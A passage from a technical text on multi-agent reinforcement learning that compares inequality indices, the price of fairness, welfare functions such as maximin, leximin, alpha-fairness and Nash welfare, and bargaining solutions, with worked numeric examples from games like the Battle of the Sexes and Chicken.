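| Gini coefficient | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|uᵢ − uⱼ\| / (2n²ū) | 0 | 0.088 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient of variation | s / ū | 0 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Jain's index | (Σᵢ uᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ uᵢ²) | 1 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| Minimum over maximum | min uᵢ / max uᵢ | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

For (10, 7) the mean is 8.5. The Gini coefficient counts the difference of 3 once in each direction, which gives 6 / (2 × 4 × 8.5) = 0.088. Jain's index is 17² / (2 × (100 + 49)) = 289/298 = 0.970. The coefficient of variation in the table uses the sample standard deviation of 2.12, which divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. Dividing by n instead gives a standard deviation of 1.5 and a coefficient of 0.18, so anyone who publishes the coefficient should state which version they used.

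The same vector can look almost perfectly equal or clearly unequal, depending on the index. Agent 2 gets 30% less than agent 1, but the Jain score is still 0.970, where 1 means perfect equality.

In a two-agent game with positive returns, all four indices depend only on the ratio of the smaller return to the larger, so they rank outcomes the same way. With more agents they can disagree. Suppose four agents share 40 units, either as (4, 12, 12, 12) or as (6, 6, 14, 14). The first division is more equal by the Gini coefficient (0.15 against 0.20) and by Jain's index (0.89 against 0.86). The second is more equal by the ratio of minimum to maximum (0.43 against 0.33), because that ratio depends only on the two extremes. A transfer between two agents in the middle therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, so the ratio meets the transfer principle only in part.

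All four indices stay the same if every return doubles, which is convenient when the unit is arbitrary. But they depend on the zero point. Adding 100 to both returns turns (10, 7) into (110, 107) and cuts the Gini coefficient from 0.088 to 0.007, even though the gap is still 3. The indices also break down when returns can be negative. For (5, −5), the mean is 0, and two of the formulas divide by it. The plain standard deviation and the gap between the agents avoid both problems, but their values change with the unit.

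### Equal returns that are worse for everyone

None of these indices rewards efficiency. The outcomes of the Battle of the Sexes show how far that can mislead:

| Outcome | Return vector | Total | Gini | Jain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to A | (10, 7) | 17 | 0.088 | 0.970 |
| Both go to B | (7, 10) | 17 | 0.088 | 0.970 |
| Fair coin between the two meetings | (8.5, 8.5) | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | (4.67, 4.67) | 9.33 | 0 | 1 |
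| Each goes to its own favourite place | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The mixed equilibrium gets a perfect score on every index, the same as the fair coin and higher than either meeting, even though each agent would do better at either meeting. Going to separate places also gets a perfect score, although it yields less than a quarter of the available total.

Similar results occur in trained systems. Zimmer and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated data centre in which 16 hosts share a network. A fixed rule that allowed every host the same bandwidth had the lowest coefficient of variation, but most of the learned policies achieved more total bandwidth. In their traffic-light simulation, FEN, the method with an efficient sub-policy and fairer ones, had a lower coefficient of variation than lights that switched at random, but the longest total waiting time of all the methods. Zimmer and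 colleagues suggest that FEN may do well on this index because its efficiency is low.

Total welfare, by contrast, does not measure how evenly welfare is shared. Every coin-flip mixture of the two meetings adds up to 17, so maximising the total gives no reason to prefer the fair coin to always sending both agents to A. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) warns that training for the sum can produce "leader-follower" dynamics, in which some agents lose out so that the total rises.

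### When equity has a price

In the Battle of the Sexes with a coin, equity does not reduce the total payoff, because each unit that agent 1 gives up goes to agent 2 in full. Efficiency and equity conflict when raising the worse-off agent's payoff by one unit lowers the others' combined payoff by more than one unit.

Efficiency and equity can conflict even in a small communication network with two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One short flow uses the first link, another uses the second, and a long flow needs both. Every unit that goes to the long flow takes a unit from each of the short ones. The highest total is 2, with 1 for each short flow and nothing for the long one. Giving every flow 1/2 makes them equal but reduces the total to 1.5.

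Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, use networks of this kind to study how large the loss can get. They define the *price of fairness* as the share of the highest possible total that a fair solution gives up:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair solution) / highest total.

In the example it is (2 − 1.5) / 2 = 25%. Bertsimas and colleagues' interest came partly from air traffic control in the United States. Researchers had shown how to reschedule flights to cut the total cost of delays, but most of these proposals remained unused. Bertsimas and colleagues put this down to fairness, since some airlines would have been worse off than under current practice.

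They derive upper bounds on the price for two kinds of fair solution. *Proportional fairness* maximises the product of the players' utilities. *Max-min fairness* first divides each player's utility by the most that player could get. It then raises the lowest of these fractions as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. For n players with equal maximum utilities, the bounds are

- proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n;
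- max-min fairness: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Players | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The network above reaches the max-min bound for three players. Proportional fairness would give the long flow 1/3 and each short flow 2/3, for a total of 5/3 and a price of fairness of 16.7%. The max-min bound can be reached with any number of players, n, but the proportional fairness bound is exact only when n is a square number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives exact bounds for the remaining values of n, lowering the two-player bound from 8.6% to 6.7%.

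These are worst cases, and a particular system may lose much less efficiency or none. They also depend on assumptions that multi-agent learning does not always meet. A central decision maker has to know every player's utilities and have full control over the allocation. The set of achievable utility vectors must also be *convex*, meaning that every weighted average of two achievable vectors is also achievable.

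Without convexity, the price of fairness can approach 100% even for two players. In Bertsimas and colleagues' example, a resource is worth 1 to a player who gets all of it, but only ε to each player if they split it. Max-min fairness selects the split, which has a total of 2ε instead of 1. Flipping a fair coin to decide who gets everything would give each player an expected 1/2 and reduce the price to zero. Agents that act independently without a shared signal face the same problem. In the one-shot Battle of the Sexes, their best equal outcome is about 4.82 each, which is 43% below the highest possible total. A shared coin flip would give them equal expected payoffs without reducing that total. If equity causes a large loss, a designer should therefore check whether the agents could share a random signal before accepting it.

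The remaining assumption is that all players have the same maximum utility. Rescaling can arrange this, but it distorts the comparison when utilities count money, minutes of delay or years of life, as *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out. With unequal maxima the max-min bound becomes

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² × (average maximum / largest maximum).

If one of two players can get at most 10 and the other at most 1, the bound rises from 11% to 51%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the worst case arises when one player has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones.

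### Robots that share out destinations

*Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) provides an early measurement of the trade-off between efficiency and fairness in trained agents. In its simulations, each vehicle had to reach a different destination while avoiding obstacles and other vehicles. The paper measured efficiency by the total distance travelled, and fairness by the mean distance divided by the standard deviation (the inverse of the coefficient of variation). A higher fairness score means the distances were more equal relative to their mean.

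During training, a rule assigned vehicles to destinations at every step, and each vehicle received a higher reward the closer it was to its assigned destination. For the efficient model, the rule minimised the total distance. For the fair model, it minimised the longest distance any vehicle had to cover, and the vehicles also received a bonus for a high fairness score. In the tests, the vehicles chose destinations without the rule, using what they could observe nearby. Aloor and colleagues trained with three vehicles and then tested teams of up to ten in a space of the same size, over 100 episodes each. The table gives medians.

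| Vehicles | Fairness score: efficient model | Fairness score: fair model | Distance: efficient model | Distance: fair model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.09 (+12%) | 4.08 | 4.04 (−1%) |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.71 (+26%) | 5.47 | 5.60 (+2%) |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.40 (+21%) | 7.40 | 8.12 (+10%) |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.30 (+24%) | 10.04 | 11.68 (+16%) |

Averaged over the four team sizes, fairness rose by 21% and distance by 7%. The increase in distance grew with team size, from zero with three vehicles to 16% with ten.

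In the largest team, with ten vehicles, about two thirds of the fair model's extra distance brought no improvement in the fairness score. A third model, which used the fair matching rule without the fairness bonus, had the same median score of 1.30 but travelled only 10.58, about 5% more than the efficient model. Aloor and colleagues observed that the fair model travelled further because vehicles in crowded conditions loitered to earn the bonus.

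The formula can reward vehicles for travelling further than they need to. If two vehicles travel 2 and 4, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 3. If the first vehicle travels an unnecessary extra 1, the score rises to 7, although the second vehicle is no better off. The score also rises to 7 if both vehicles add a detour of 4 to their original distances, because the mean goes up and the spread stays the same. An index that divides by the mean can therefore reward waste when it measures something that should be kept low, such as distance travelled.

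Two other results from these tests show that either figure can mislead on its own. With ten vehicles, a model trained on random matches had a fairness score of 1.32, slightly higher than the fair model's, but it travelled a distance of 13.79 and only 79% of its vehicles reached a destination. With three vehicles, FEN travelled just 1.52, far less than any other method, because only 10% of its vehicles arrived, so distance measures efficiency only among systems that finish the task.

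### Efficiency, comfort and fairness in larger systems

Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, split the question further by separating the system's efficiency from the agents' own comfort. Their agents do not learn policies by reinforcement. Each one picks a plan from a short list, such as a household's schedule for using electricity, and revises its choice as summaries of the others' choices pass up and down a tree-shaped network. The agents jointly minimise

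γG + βL + αU, with α + β + γ = 1.

G measures the system's inefficiency, which here means how unevenly the combined load is spread. L is the average discomfort of the chosen plans. U measures unfairness as the standard deviation of discomfort across agents.

Nikolić and colleagues ran this with 1,000 agents in each of three cases: electricity users from a simulated dataset of 5,600, users of a bike-sharing system, and synthetic agents. They tried 5,151 combinations of the three weights and repeated the experiments 1,000 times with the agents in different positions in the tree. All three costs settled within 35 rounds. With the weight divided equally between inefficiency and unfairness, unfairness dropped sharply among the electricity users but stayed about the same in the other two cases. The researchers explain that discomfort was very unequal among the electricity users to begin with but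 already even among the cyclists. That explanation fits poorly with their conclusion, which cites the cyclists as a case where pursuing efficiency alone puts disproportionate discomfort on a few.

For the cyclists, only 17 of the 5,151 solutions, or 0.33%, were Pareto-optimal across the three costs, so almost any choice of weights gave a result that another choice improved on. The weights are also hard to interpret, because a weight of one half on fairness does not give fairness half the influence on the result. The inefficiency cost was so much larger than the others that it dominated most combinations, and the trade-off responded best to weights between 0.9 and 1.

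Average discomfort has to appear next to its spread, as the electricity data show. The discomfort cost is 0 for keeping the original schedule and between 0.93 and 0.99 for each of the nine alternatives. Unfairness is therefore close to zero both when nobody changes schedule and when everybody does, even though average discomfort is much higher in the second case.

A weighted sum does not always prevent the second kind of equality. Suppose two agents have discomforts of 0 and 0.4, so L and U are both 0.2. Raising the first agent's discomfort to 0.4 lowers U to 0 and raises L to 0.4. If G does not change, the weighted sum falls whenever α is greater than β, and the system makes one agent worse off without benefiting anyone. Designers can avoid this by giving average discomfort at least as much weight as unfairness, though the safe ratio is different with more agents.

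### What to publish about a trained system

A report on a learned solution should give the return vector, an efficiency figure and an equity figure. If the agents' returns are in comparable units, the efficiency figure can be total welfare as a share of the best total known to be available. The mixed equilibrium has a perfect equity score but scores only 55% on this measure. If the units are not comparable, the total means little, and the evaluator can instead state whether any known joint policy dominates the solution. For equity, the Gini coefficient suits returns with a meaningful zero, but the standard deviation is safer for costs and for returns that may be negative.

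The vector is necessary because the two summary figures can be identical for very different outcomes. If four agents share 40 units as (4, 12, 12, 12) or as (8, 8, 8, 16), the totals, Gini coefficients (0.15), coefficients of variation and Jain's indices (0.89) are all the same. Yet the first split gives one agent a third of what each of the others gets, while the second gives one agent twice as much as each of the others. With thousands of agents, a table of the lowest, middle and highest returns can replace the full list.

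These figures should be calculated for each training run before any averaging. If half of the runs in the Battle of the Sexes end at (10, 7) and half at (7, 10), the average vector is (8.5, 8.5), with a Gini coefficient of 0. But each trained system has a coefficient of 0.088, so whichever one is deployed will split the rewards unevenly.

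## Choosing a fairness criterion

When one outcome has a higher total return and another has a higher minimum return, a designer needs a welfare function to choose between them. This choice doesn't arise with a single agent because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, the sum and the minimum both equal that agent's return. With several agents there are many candidates, and Chen and Hooker (2021), who surveyed equity criteria, find no generally accepted way to express fairness as a formula. They observe that researchers often choose one ad hoc. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists minimum welfare, generalized Gini welfare and Nash welfare as popular choices.

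### Four outcomes

Suppose two agents can reach only four outcomes and cannot choose among those outcomes at random. The agents' returns are in the same unit, and zero means the same for both. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Outcome | Return vector | Total | Product | Lowest return | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (12, 2) | **14** | 24 | 2 | 0.357 |
| Q | (8, 5) | 13 | **40** | 5 | 0.115 |
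| R | (6, 5.9) | 11.9 | 35.4 | **5.9** | 0.004 |
| S | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | 3 | **0** |

Each column has a different winner. Minimising inequality alone selects S, although both agents would get more at Q or at R.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) adds a second objection to using equality as a stand-in for fairness. A measure of equality gives no particular priority to those who have least, so it can score a transfer among millionaires as highly as one that helps the very poor.

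### The sum, the minimum and leximin

The *utilitarian* rule maximises U₁ + … + Uₙ, valuing a unit of return equally whoever receives it. It selects P over Q because agent 1 gains 4 and agent 2 loses only 3. The rule is impartial and efficient, but *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such linear rules generally fail on equity. If (7, 7) were also available, it would only tie with (12, 2).

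*Maximin* maximises the lowest return, min Uᵢ, and selects R. The philosopher John Rawls gave its best-known defence. As Chen and Hooker recount it, people choose a policy behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Rawls argues that no rational person would accept a policy that leaves her worst off unless she would do even worse under any other. He meant this for designing social institutions and for goods that everyone wants, so applying it to robots or network traffic needs a further argument.

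Maximin sets no limit on what the other agents may lose. It would still choose R over Q if Q were (800, 5). *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) describes a common form of the problem, in which guaranteeing one agent a certain level greatly reduces what the others get, even though that agent could not achieve much on its own. Maximin also ignores every return above the lowest, so it ranks (5, 5) and (8, 5) equally and can select a dominated outcome.

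*Leximin* fixes that last problem by comparing the lowest returns first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on. For three agents, maximin ranks the returns (3, 3, 100) and (3, 4, 4) equally, while leximin ranks (3, 4, 4) higher. Leximin's choice is always efficient, but here one agent loses 96 so that another can gain 1. No continuous score can reproduce leximin's ordering, so gradient-based training methods can only approximate it.

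### Weights that depend on rank

*Generalized Gini welfare* sorts the returns from lowest to highest, u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and adds them up with decreasing weights:

G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a weighted sum of sorted returns, with the largest weight on the lowest return, meets the conditions for a fair welfare function. Sorting makes it impartial, the decreasing weights reward transfers to those who have less, and the positive weights make it efficient. Zimmer and colleagues list three limiting cases: equal weights give the sum, a weight of zero on everything but the lowest return gives maximin, and weights that fall off ever more steeply approach leximin. They require strictly decreasing weights because the function is no longer equitable if the weights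 are equal, or efficient if some are zero.

With two agents and weights of 1 and w, the score is

u₍₁₎ + w·u₍₂₎ = (1 − w) × lowest return + w × total,

which is a blend of maximin and the sum. In the example, P wins when w is above 0.75, Q when it is between 0.45 and 0.75, and R when it is lower.

The formula works with negative returns, and adding the same amount to everyone's return leaves the ranking unchanged. Its drawback is that the weights depend only on the agents' rank. With w = 0.5, one more unit for the worse-off agent justifies taking up to two from the other, whether the gap between them is 10 or 4. Someone also has to choose the weights, and Chen and Hooker see no obvious basis for doing so. They add that reproducing leximin requires weights that vary so much in size that they cause numerical errors.

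Some designers multiply the total by one minus the Gini coefficient without explicitly choosing a criterion. This combines efficiency with a separate index, the second of the two approaches that Kumar and Yeoh distinguish, but it still sets how much priority worse-off agents get. Chen and Hooker show that the product equals the total minus a fixed multiple of the gaps between agents, and ask why that multiple should be the right one. When the returns are sorted from lowest to highest, the formula is generalized Gini welfare with weights proportional to 2n − 1, 2n − 3, …, 3, 1. With two agents, the weights are 3 and 1, which selects R. With ten agents, a unit for the worst-off counts 19 times as much as a unit for the best-off.

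### Nash welfare and the alpha-fair family

*Nash welfare* is the product of the agents' returns, U₁ × … × Uₙ, so it depends on proportional changes in return rather than the absolute changes that matter for the sum. Moving from Q to R raises agent 2's return by 18% and cuts agent 1's by 25%. This multiplies the product by 1.18 × 0.75 = 0.885, so Q has higher Nash welfare than R. Q also has higher Nash welfare than P, because moving from Q to P raises agent 1's return by 50% but cuts agent 2's by 60%, which multiplies the product by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

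The *alpha-fair* family contains the sum, the product and maximin as special or limiting cases:

W(u) = Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1, and W(u) = Σᵢ log uᵢ for α = 1.

At α = 0, the α-fairness formula is the sum of the agents' returns. At α = 1, it is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which equals the logarithm of their product, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as the product. As α grows, the ranking depends increasingly on the lowest return. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces the formula to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used it to rank income distributions, with α measuring aversion to inequality. Mo and Walrand later used it to divide bandwidth in networks.

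The raw scores are hard to read, since they are negative when α is above 1. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) rewrites them as a generalised mean that ranks outcomes in the same way:

ρ(u) = ( (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α)), or the geometric mean when α = 1.

This is the return that would be exactly as good if every agent got it. For the four outcomes it gives

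| Outcome | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (12, 2) | **7.00** | 4.90 | 3.43 | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Q (8, 5) | 6.50 | **6.32** | **6.15** | 5.74 | 5.00 |
| R (6, 5.9) | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 | **5.95** | **5.90** |
| S (3, 3) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

As α increases, the choice changes from P to Q at α ≈ 0.27 and from Q to R at α ≈ 3.3. At α = 2, someone using this measure would accept a cut in Q's average return from 6.5 to 6.15 in exchange for an equal split.

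Chen and Hooker explain that if agent j has more than agent i, a small gain for i makes up for a loss to j that is (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large. At P the ratio is 6, so a small gain for agent 2 makes up for a loss in agent 1's return that is 6 times as large at α = 1, 36 times at α = 2 and 7,776 times at α = 5. They object that α has no meaning apart from this role, so a designer has no basis for choosing its value.

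A designer can use the exchange rate to help choose α by asking the people affected how much they would take from an agent with 8 units to give one unit to an agent with 4. If they say 4 units, then 2^α = 4 and α = 2. But α = 2 also implies a rate of 100 to 1 when one agent has ten times as much as the other, and they may not accept that. In that case, no value of α fits their views.

Another approach uses a parameter, Δ, in the same unit as the returns. Chen and Hooker build on a rule by Hooker and Williams that gives an agent priority if its return is within Δ of the lowest. With Δ = 0 the rule maximizes the sum of returns, and with a large enough Δ it is maximin. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods in that field, notes that people may be able to interpret Δ in practical situations where they cannot interpret α.

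Here, all of these functions apply to expected returns. Computing welfare for each episode and then averaging it is a different objective. In the Battle of the Sexes with a fair coin, the product of the expected returns is 8.5 × 8.5 = 72.25, but the product in every episode is 70, the same as without the coin. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment, though this assumes that expected returns are what matter.

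### Bargaining solutions and their axioms

Bargaining theory derives some of the same formulas from *axioms*, properties that any acceptable rule should have, by working out which rules satisfy all of them. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) models two people who can cooperate in more than one way. Its inputs are the set of utility pairs they could agree on and the disagreement point d. The set is convex because the two people can agree to choose between outcomes at random.

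Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the main axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: no available outcome dominates the chosen one. The weak version rules out only outcomes that *every* agent could improve on.
- *Symmetry*: if the agents are in interchangeable positions, they get the same.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the unit or the zero point of one agent's returns does not change which outcome the rule selects. *Translation invariance* requires this only for the zero point.
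- *Contraction independence*: removing outcomes that the rule did not select makes no difference.
- *Individual monotonicity*: an agent does not lose when more outcomes become available, as long as the most that each other agent could hope for stays the same. *Strong monotonicity* drops that proviso.

Three rules result. In the table, aᵢ is agent i's *aspiration*, the most it can get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point.

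| Solution | Maximises | Axioms that single it out | Main axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The product of the gains Uᵢ − dᵢ | Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, contraction independence | Individual monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The lowest ratio (Uᵢ − dᵢ) / (aᵢ − dᵢ) | Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, individual monotonicity | Contraction independence |
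| Egalitarian | The lowest gain Uᵢ − dᵢ | Weak Pareto optimality, symmetry, translation invariance, strong monotonicity | Scale invariance |

Nash's proof starts by rescaling the returns so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). No available outcome can then have a total above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The set of available outcomes therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose points all have totals of at most 2. In that larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality require choosing (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the choice in the original set.

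Contraction independence is the contested axiom. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes a different set of axioms, and an example shows why one might want them. Suppose the agents can choose (10, 0), (0, 10), (7.5, 7.5) or any lottery among them, with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select (7.5, 7.5). Now suppose (10, 7) becomes available. Each agent's highest possible payoff is still 10, but the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), so agent 2 loses 0.5 because the pair's options improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives each agent about 7.69.

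Its own weakness is that an outcome it doesn't use can still affect the solution. In the four-outcome example with lotteries allowed, the aspirations are 12 and 5.9, and the rule selects a lottery of about 21% P and 79% Q. The returns are (8.86, 4.36), or 74% of each agent's aspiration. R is not part of this lottery, but removing it lowers agent 2's aspiration to 5 and shifts the solution to (9.43, 3.93), which reduces agent 2's return by about a tenth. In a learning system, an aspiration is usually an estimate from a separate training run, so an error in that estimate directly changes the split. For more than two agents, *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the rule to groups in machine learning by maximizing the smallest relative gain, with a leximin version to break ties.

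The egalitarian solution applies maximin to the agents' gains. If it requires exactly equal gains, it selects (5.9, 5.9) in the example, which discards 0.1 of the return agent 1 would get at R. Because it can discard return in this way, it satisfies only weak Pareto optimality in general, whereas leximin keeps the extra return.

The shape of an agent's payoff function also affects its share. Kıbrıs considers a country negotiating with the European Union over its tariff rate t, where the EU's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t. All three rules select t = 1/2. If the country's payoff is √t instead, which makes the country more risk-averse, the Nash solution falls to t = 1/3 and the other two to 0.38. A designer who takes the square root of one agent's returns to stabilize its training could therefore shrink that agent's share.

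These bargaining solutions may not be theories of fairness. Nash interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill, and Kıbrıs notes that one can read a bargaining rule as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as advice to an arbitrator. Chen and Hooker object that scale invariance arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness needs. This objection to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is much stronger when agents' returns are comparable than when they are not.

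### Raising one agent's fallback

The disagreement point d can determine the result. With d = (0, 0), the product of gains is highest at Q. If agent 1 would instead get 7 without cooperation while agent 2 would still get 0, the disagreement point becomes d = (7, 0).

| Outcome | Product of gains, d = (0, 0) | Product of gains, d = (7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| P (12, 2) | 12 × 2 = 24 | 5 × 2 = **10** |
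| Q (8, 5) | 8 × 5 = **40** | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| R (6, 5.9) | 6 × 5.9 = 35.4 | Agent 1 would refuse |
| S (3, 3) | 3 × 3 = 9 | Agent 1 would refuse |

The Nash choice moves from Q to P when agent 1's fallback passes 16/3 (about 5.33), and agent 2's return drops from 5 to 2 although the four outcomes have not changed. The shift is less abrupt if lotteries are allowed. At d = (7, 0), the solution is then a lottery of 71% P and 29% Q, with expected returns of (10.83, 2.88).

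Switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian rule would not help agent 2, because both also select P among the four outcomes at d = (7, 0). Chen and Hooker point out that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair result even if the bargaining is perfectly rational. P may be defensible if agent 1 gets its 7 from its own work, but it is much harder to defend if agent 1 gets it by blocking a road that both agents need.

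Side payments remove most of the conflict. Nash showed that when two bargainers can pay each other, and money measures utility well enough, the solution maximises their total payoff and gives both the same gain over d. With d = (0, 0), the agents would choose P and agent 1 would pay agent 2 5, leaving them with (7, 7). Agent 2 does better than in any of the four outcomes without payments, and agent 1 does better than in R. With d = (7, 0), equal gains would leave them with (10.5, 3.5).

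### Envy-freeness and proportionality

Two other criteria come from the study of how to divide goods. A division is *envy-free* if no one prefers another's share to their own. It is *proportional* if each of n people values their own share at 1/n of the whole or more. Neither requires comparing one person's utility with another's, since each person judges the shares by their own values. Zimmer and colleagues note that earlier work on fairness in multi-agent systems focused on resource allocation, and on envy-freeness in particular.

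These criteria suit a cake, a block of bandwidth or a stock of spare parts, because one person could take over another's share, but joint behaviour has no such shares. In the Battle of the Sexes, when both agents go to A, agent 2 may prefer agent 1's 10 points, but both agents are already doing the same thing and differ only in how they value it. Swapping policies instead of shares would change what happens to both agents, and it has no clear meaning when they have different actions or observations.

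Proportionality is easier to adapt, because an agent's aspiration can serve as the value of the whole. With d = (0, 0), agent 1 should get at least 6 and agent 2 at least 2.95. Q and R pass, while P and S fail. Proportionality is therefore a useful minimum standard, though it does not decide between Q and R. If no returns are negative, agents that can draw lots can always meet it by drawing for who gets its favourite outcome.

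### The textbook's product of returns

Albrecht and colleagues define the fairness of a joint policy as

F(π) = U₁(π) × … × Uₙ(π),

and call a joint policy fairness-optimal if it maximises F. They motivate this with three return vectors that have the same total: (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) score 5, 8 and 9. With a fixed total, the equal split does have the highest product for two agents. For three or more this depends on the returns being positive. For example, (−1, −1, 5) has the same total as (1, 1, 1) but a product of 5 instead of 1.

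The name can mislead, because F also rewards larger payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes without a coin, both meetings are fairness-optimal with a product of 70, while the best equal outcome for independent agents, about 4.82 each, has a product of only 23. This ranking is sensible, but F combines efficiency and equity in one number, so it should not be used as a measure of equity.

The textbook itself warns that returns of zero or below cause trouble. It also remarks that fairness optimality does not imply Pareto optimality. This is true in general, but the implication does hold when all returns are positive. Suppose that π maximises F and that Uᵢ(π) > 0 for every agent. If some π′ dominated π, every agent would have Uᵢ(π′) ≥ Uᵢ(π) > 0, and some agent k would have Uₖ(π′) > Uₖ(π). Then

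F(π′) / F(π) = [U₁(π′)/U₁(π)] × … × [Uₙ(π′)/Uₙ(π)] ≥ Uₖ(π′)/Uₖ(π) > 1,

so π would not maximise F after all. The proof needs positive returns only at π itself, because any policy that dominates π then has positive returns too.

The division is impossible when an agent's return is zero. If the only available outcomes are (0, 1) and (0, 5), both have a product of 0, so both are fairness-optimal even though the second dominates the first. When no returns are negative, a dominated outcome can be fairness-optimal only if every available outcome gives at least one agent zero.

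The inequality fails for negative returns, because multiplying by a negative number reverses it. In the textbook's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only fairness-optimal joint policy, because the agents' losses total at most 6, so the product of their returns is highest when each loses 3. An algorithm that maximised F in this game would train both agents to defect.

Maximising the product of agents' gains is well defined if gains are measured from a disagreement point and some outcome gives every agent a positive gain. If no outcome does, a designer can first maximise the number of agents who gain, and then the product of those agents' gains.

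### Matching the rule to the problem

Zimmer and colleagues leave the choice of welfare function to the problem at hand. Several features of a problem narrow it down:

- If the agents' owners can pay each other, maximise the total and settle the division separately. The sum is also reasonable when many small decisions affect the same agents and their gains and losses roughly even out.
- If a low return means danger or hardship, maximin or leximin fits. It is worth checking first what the other agents would lose. A fixed minimum for everyone, with a milder rule above it, often protects the worst-off agent at a lower cost.
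- If returns are comparable, positive and have a real zero, the alpha-fair family lets the people affected set the trade-off through the exchange rate.
- If returns are comparable but can be negative, as with costs and delays, generalized Gini welfare is safer.
- If returns are not comparable, use the Nash solution, provided that the disagreement point is credible and was not itself the result of unfair treatment. Kalai-Smorodinsky is an alternative where an agent's potential should affect its share and someone can measure that potential reliably.
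- If the agents are dividing goods that any of them could use, envy-freeness and proportionality apply directly.

If these considerations leave more than one rule, a designer can check how much the chosen outcome depends on the rule. In the example, Q is selected for every α from about 0.27 to 3.3, for generalized Gini weights w from 0.45 to 0.75, and under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule without lotteries. People who disagree about α by a factor of ten could therefore still agree on Q. Choosing P or R requires a more extreme view, either that inequality hardly matters or that the worse-off agent has nearly absolute priority, and anyone who chooses one of them should be ready to defend that view.

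## Whether self-interested agents will keep to a fair outcome

A fairness criterion selects a return vector, but agents that each maximise their own return may not keep to the joint policy that produces it. If one agent can gain by switching, further training will tend to move it away from the fair policy, and its owner has a reason to retrain it after deployment. How fair an outcome the agents can sustain depends on whether they share a signal and whether they will interact again.

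### Chicken in a single round

In Chicken, each of the two drivers can stay on the road or leave it. The textbook's full payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Agent 1 leaves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The outcome in which both agents leave is best under the sum, the product and maximin, so efficiency and equity do not conflict here. Any difficulty comes from incentives alone.

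An agent that expects the other to leave gets 7 by staying and 6 by leaving, so mutual leaving is not a Nash equilibrium. An agent that expects the other to stay gets 2 by leaving and 0 by staying. In the equilibria without randomising, therefore, one agent stays and the other leaves, with payoffs of (7, 2) or (2, 7).

In a symmetric equilibrium, each agent stays with probability s. Staying has an expected return of 7(1 − s), and leaving has an expected return of 2s + 6(1 − s) = 6 − 4s. These are equal when s = 1/3, so each agent expects 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. The agents have equal expected returns, but one time in nine both stay and get nothing.

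### A signal that each agent sees only in part

In the Battle of the Sexes, a shared coin gave both agents a good and equal return. It does not help in Chicken, where a fair toss between (7, 2) and (2, 7) gives each agent 4.5, less than the symmetric equilibrium gives. A mediator can do better by telling each agent only its own part of the plan.

Suppose the mediator draws "both leave" with probability a, each of the two outcomes in which one agent stays with probability b, and "both stay" with probability c, so that a + 2b + c = 1. UPC's *Solution concepts* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, states the condition for a correlated equilibrium one recommendation at a time:

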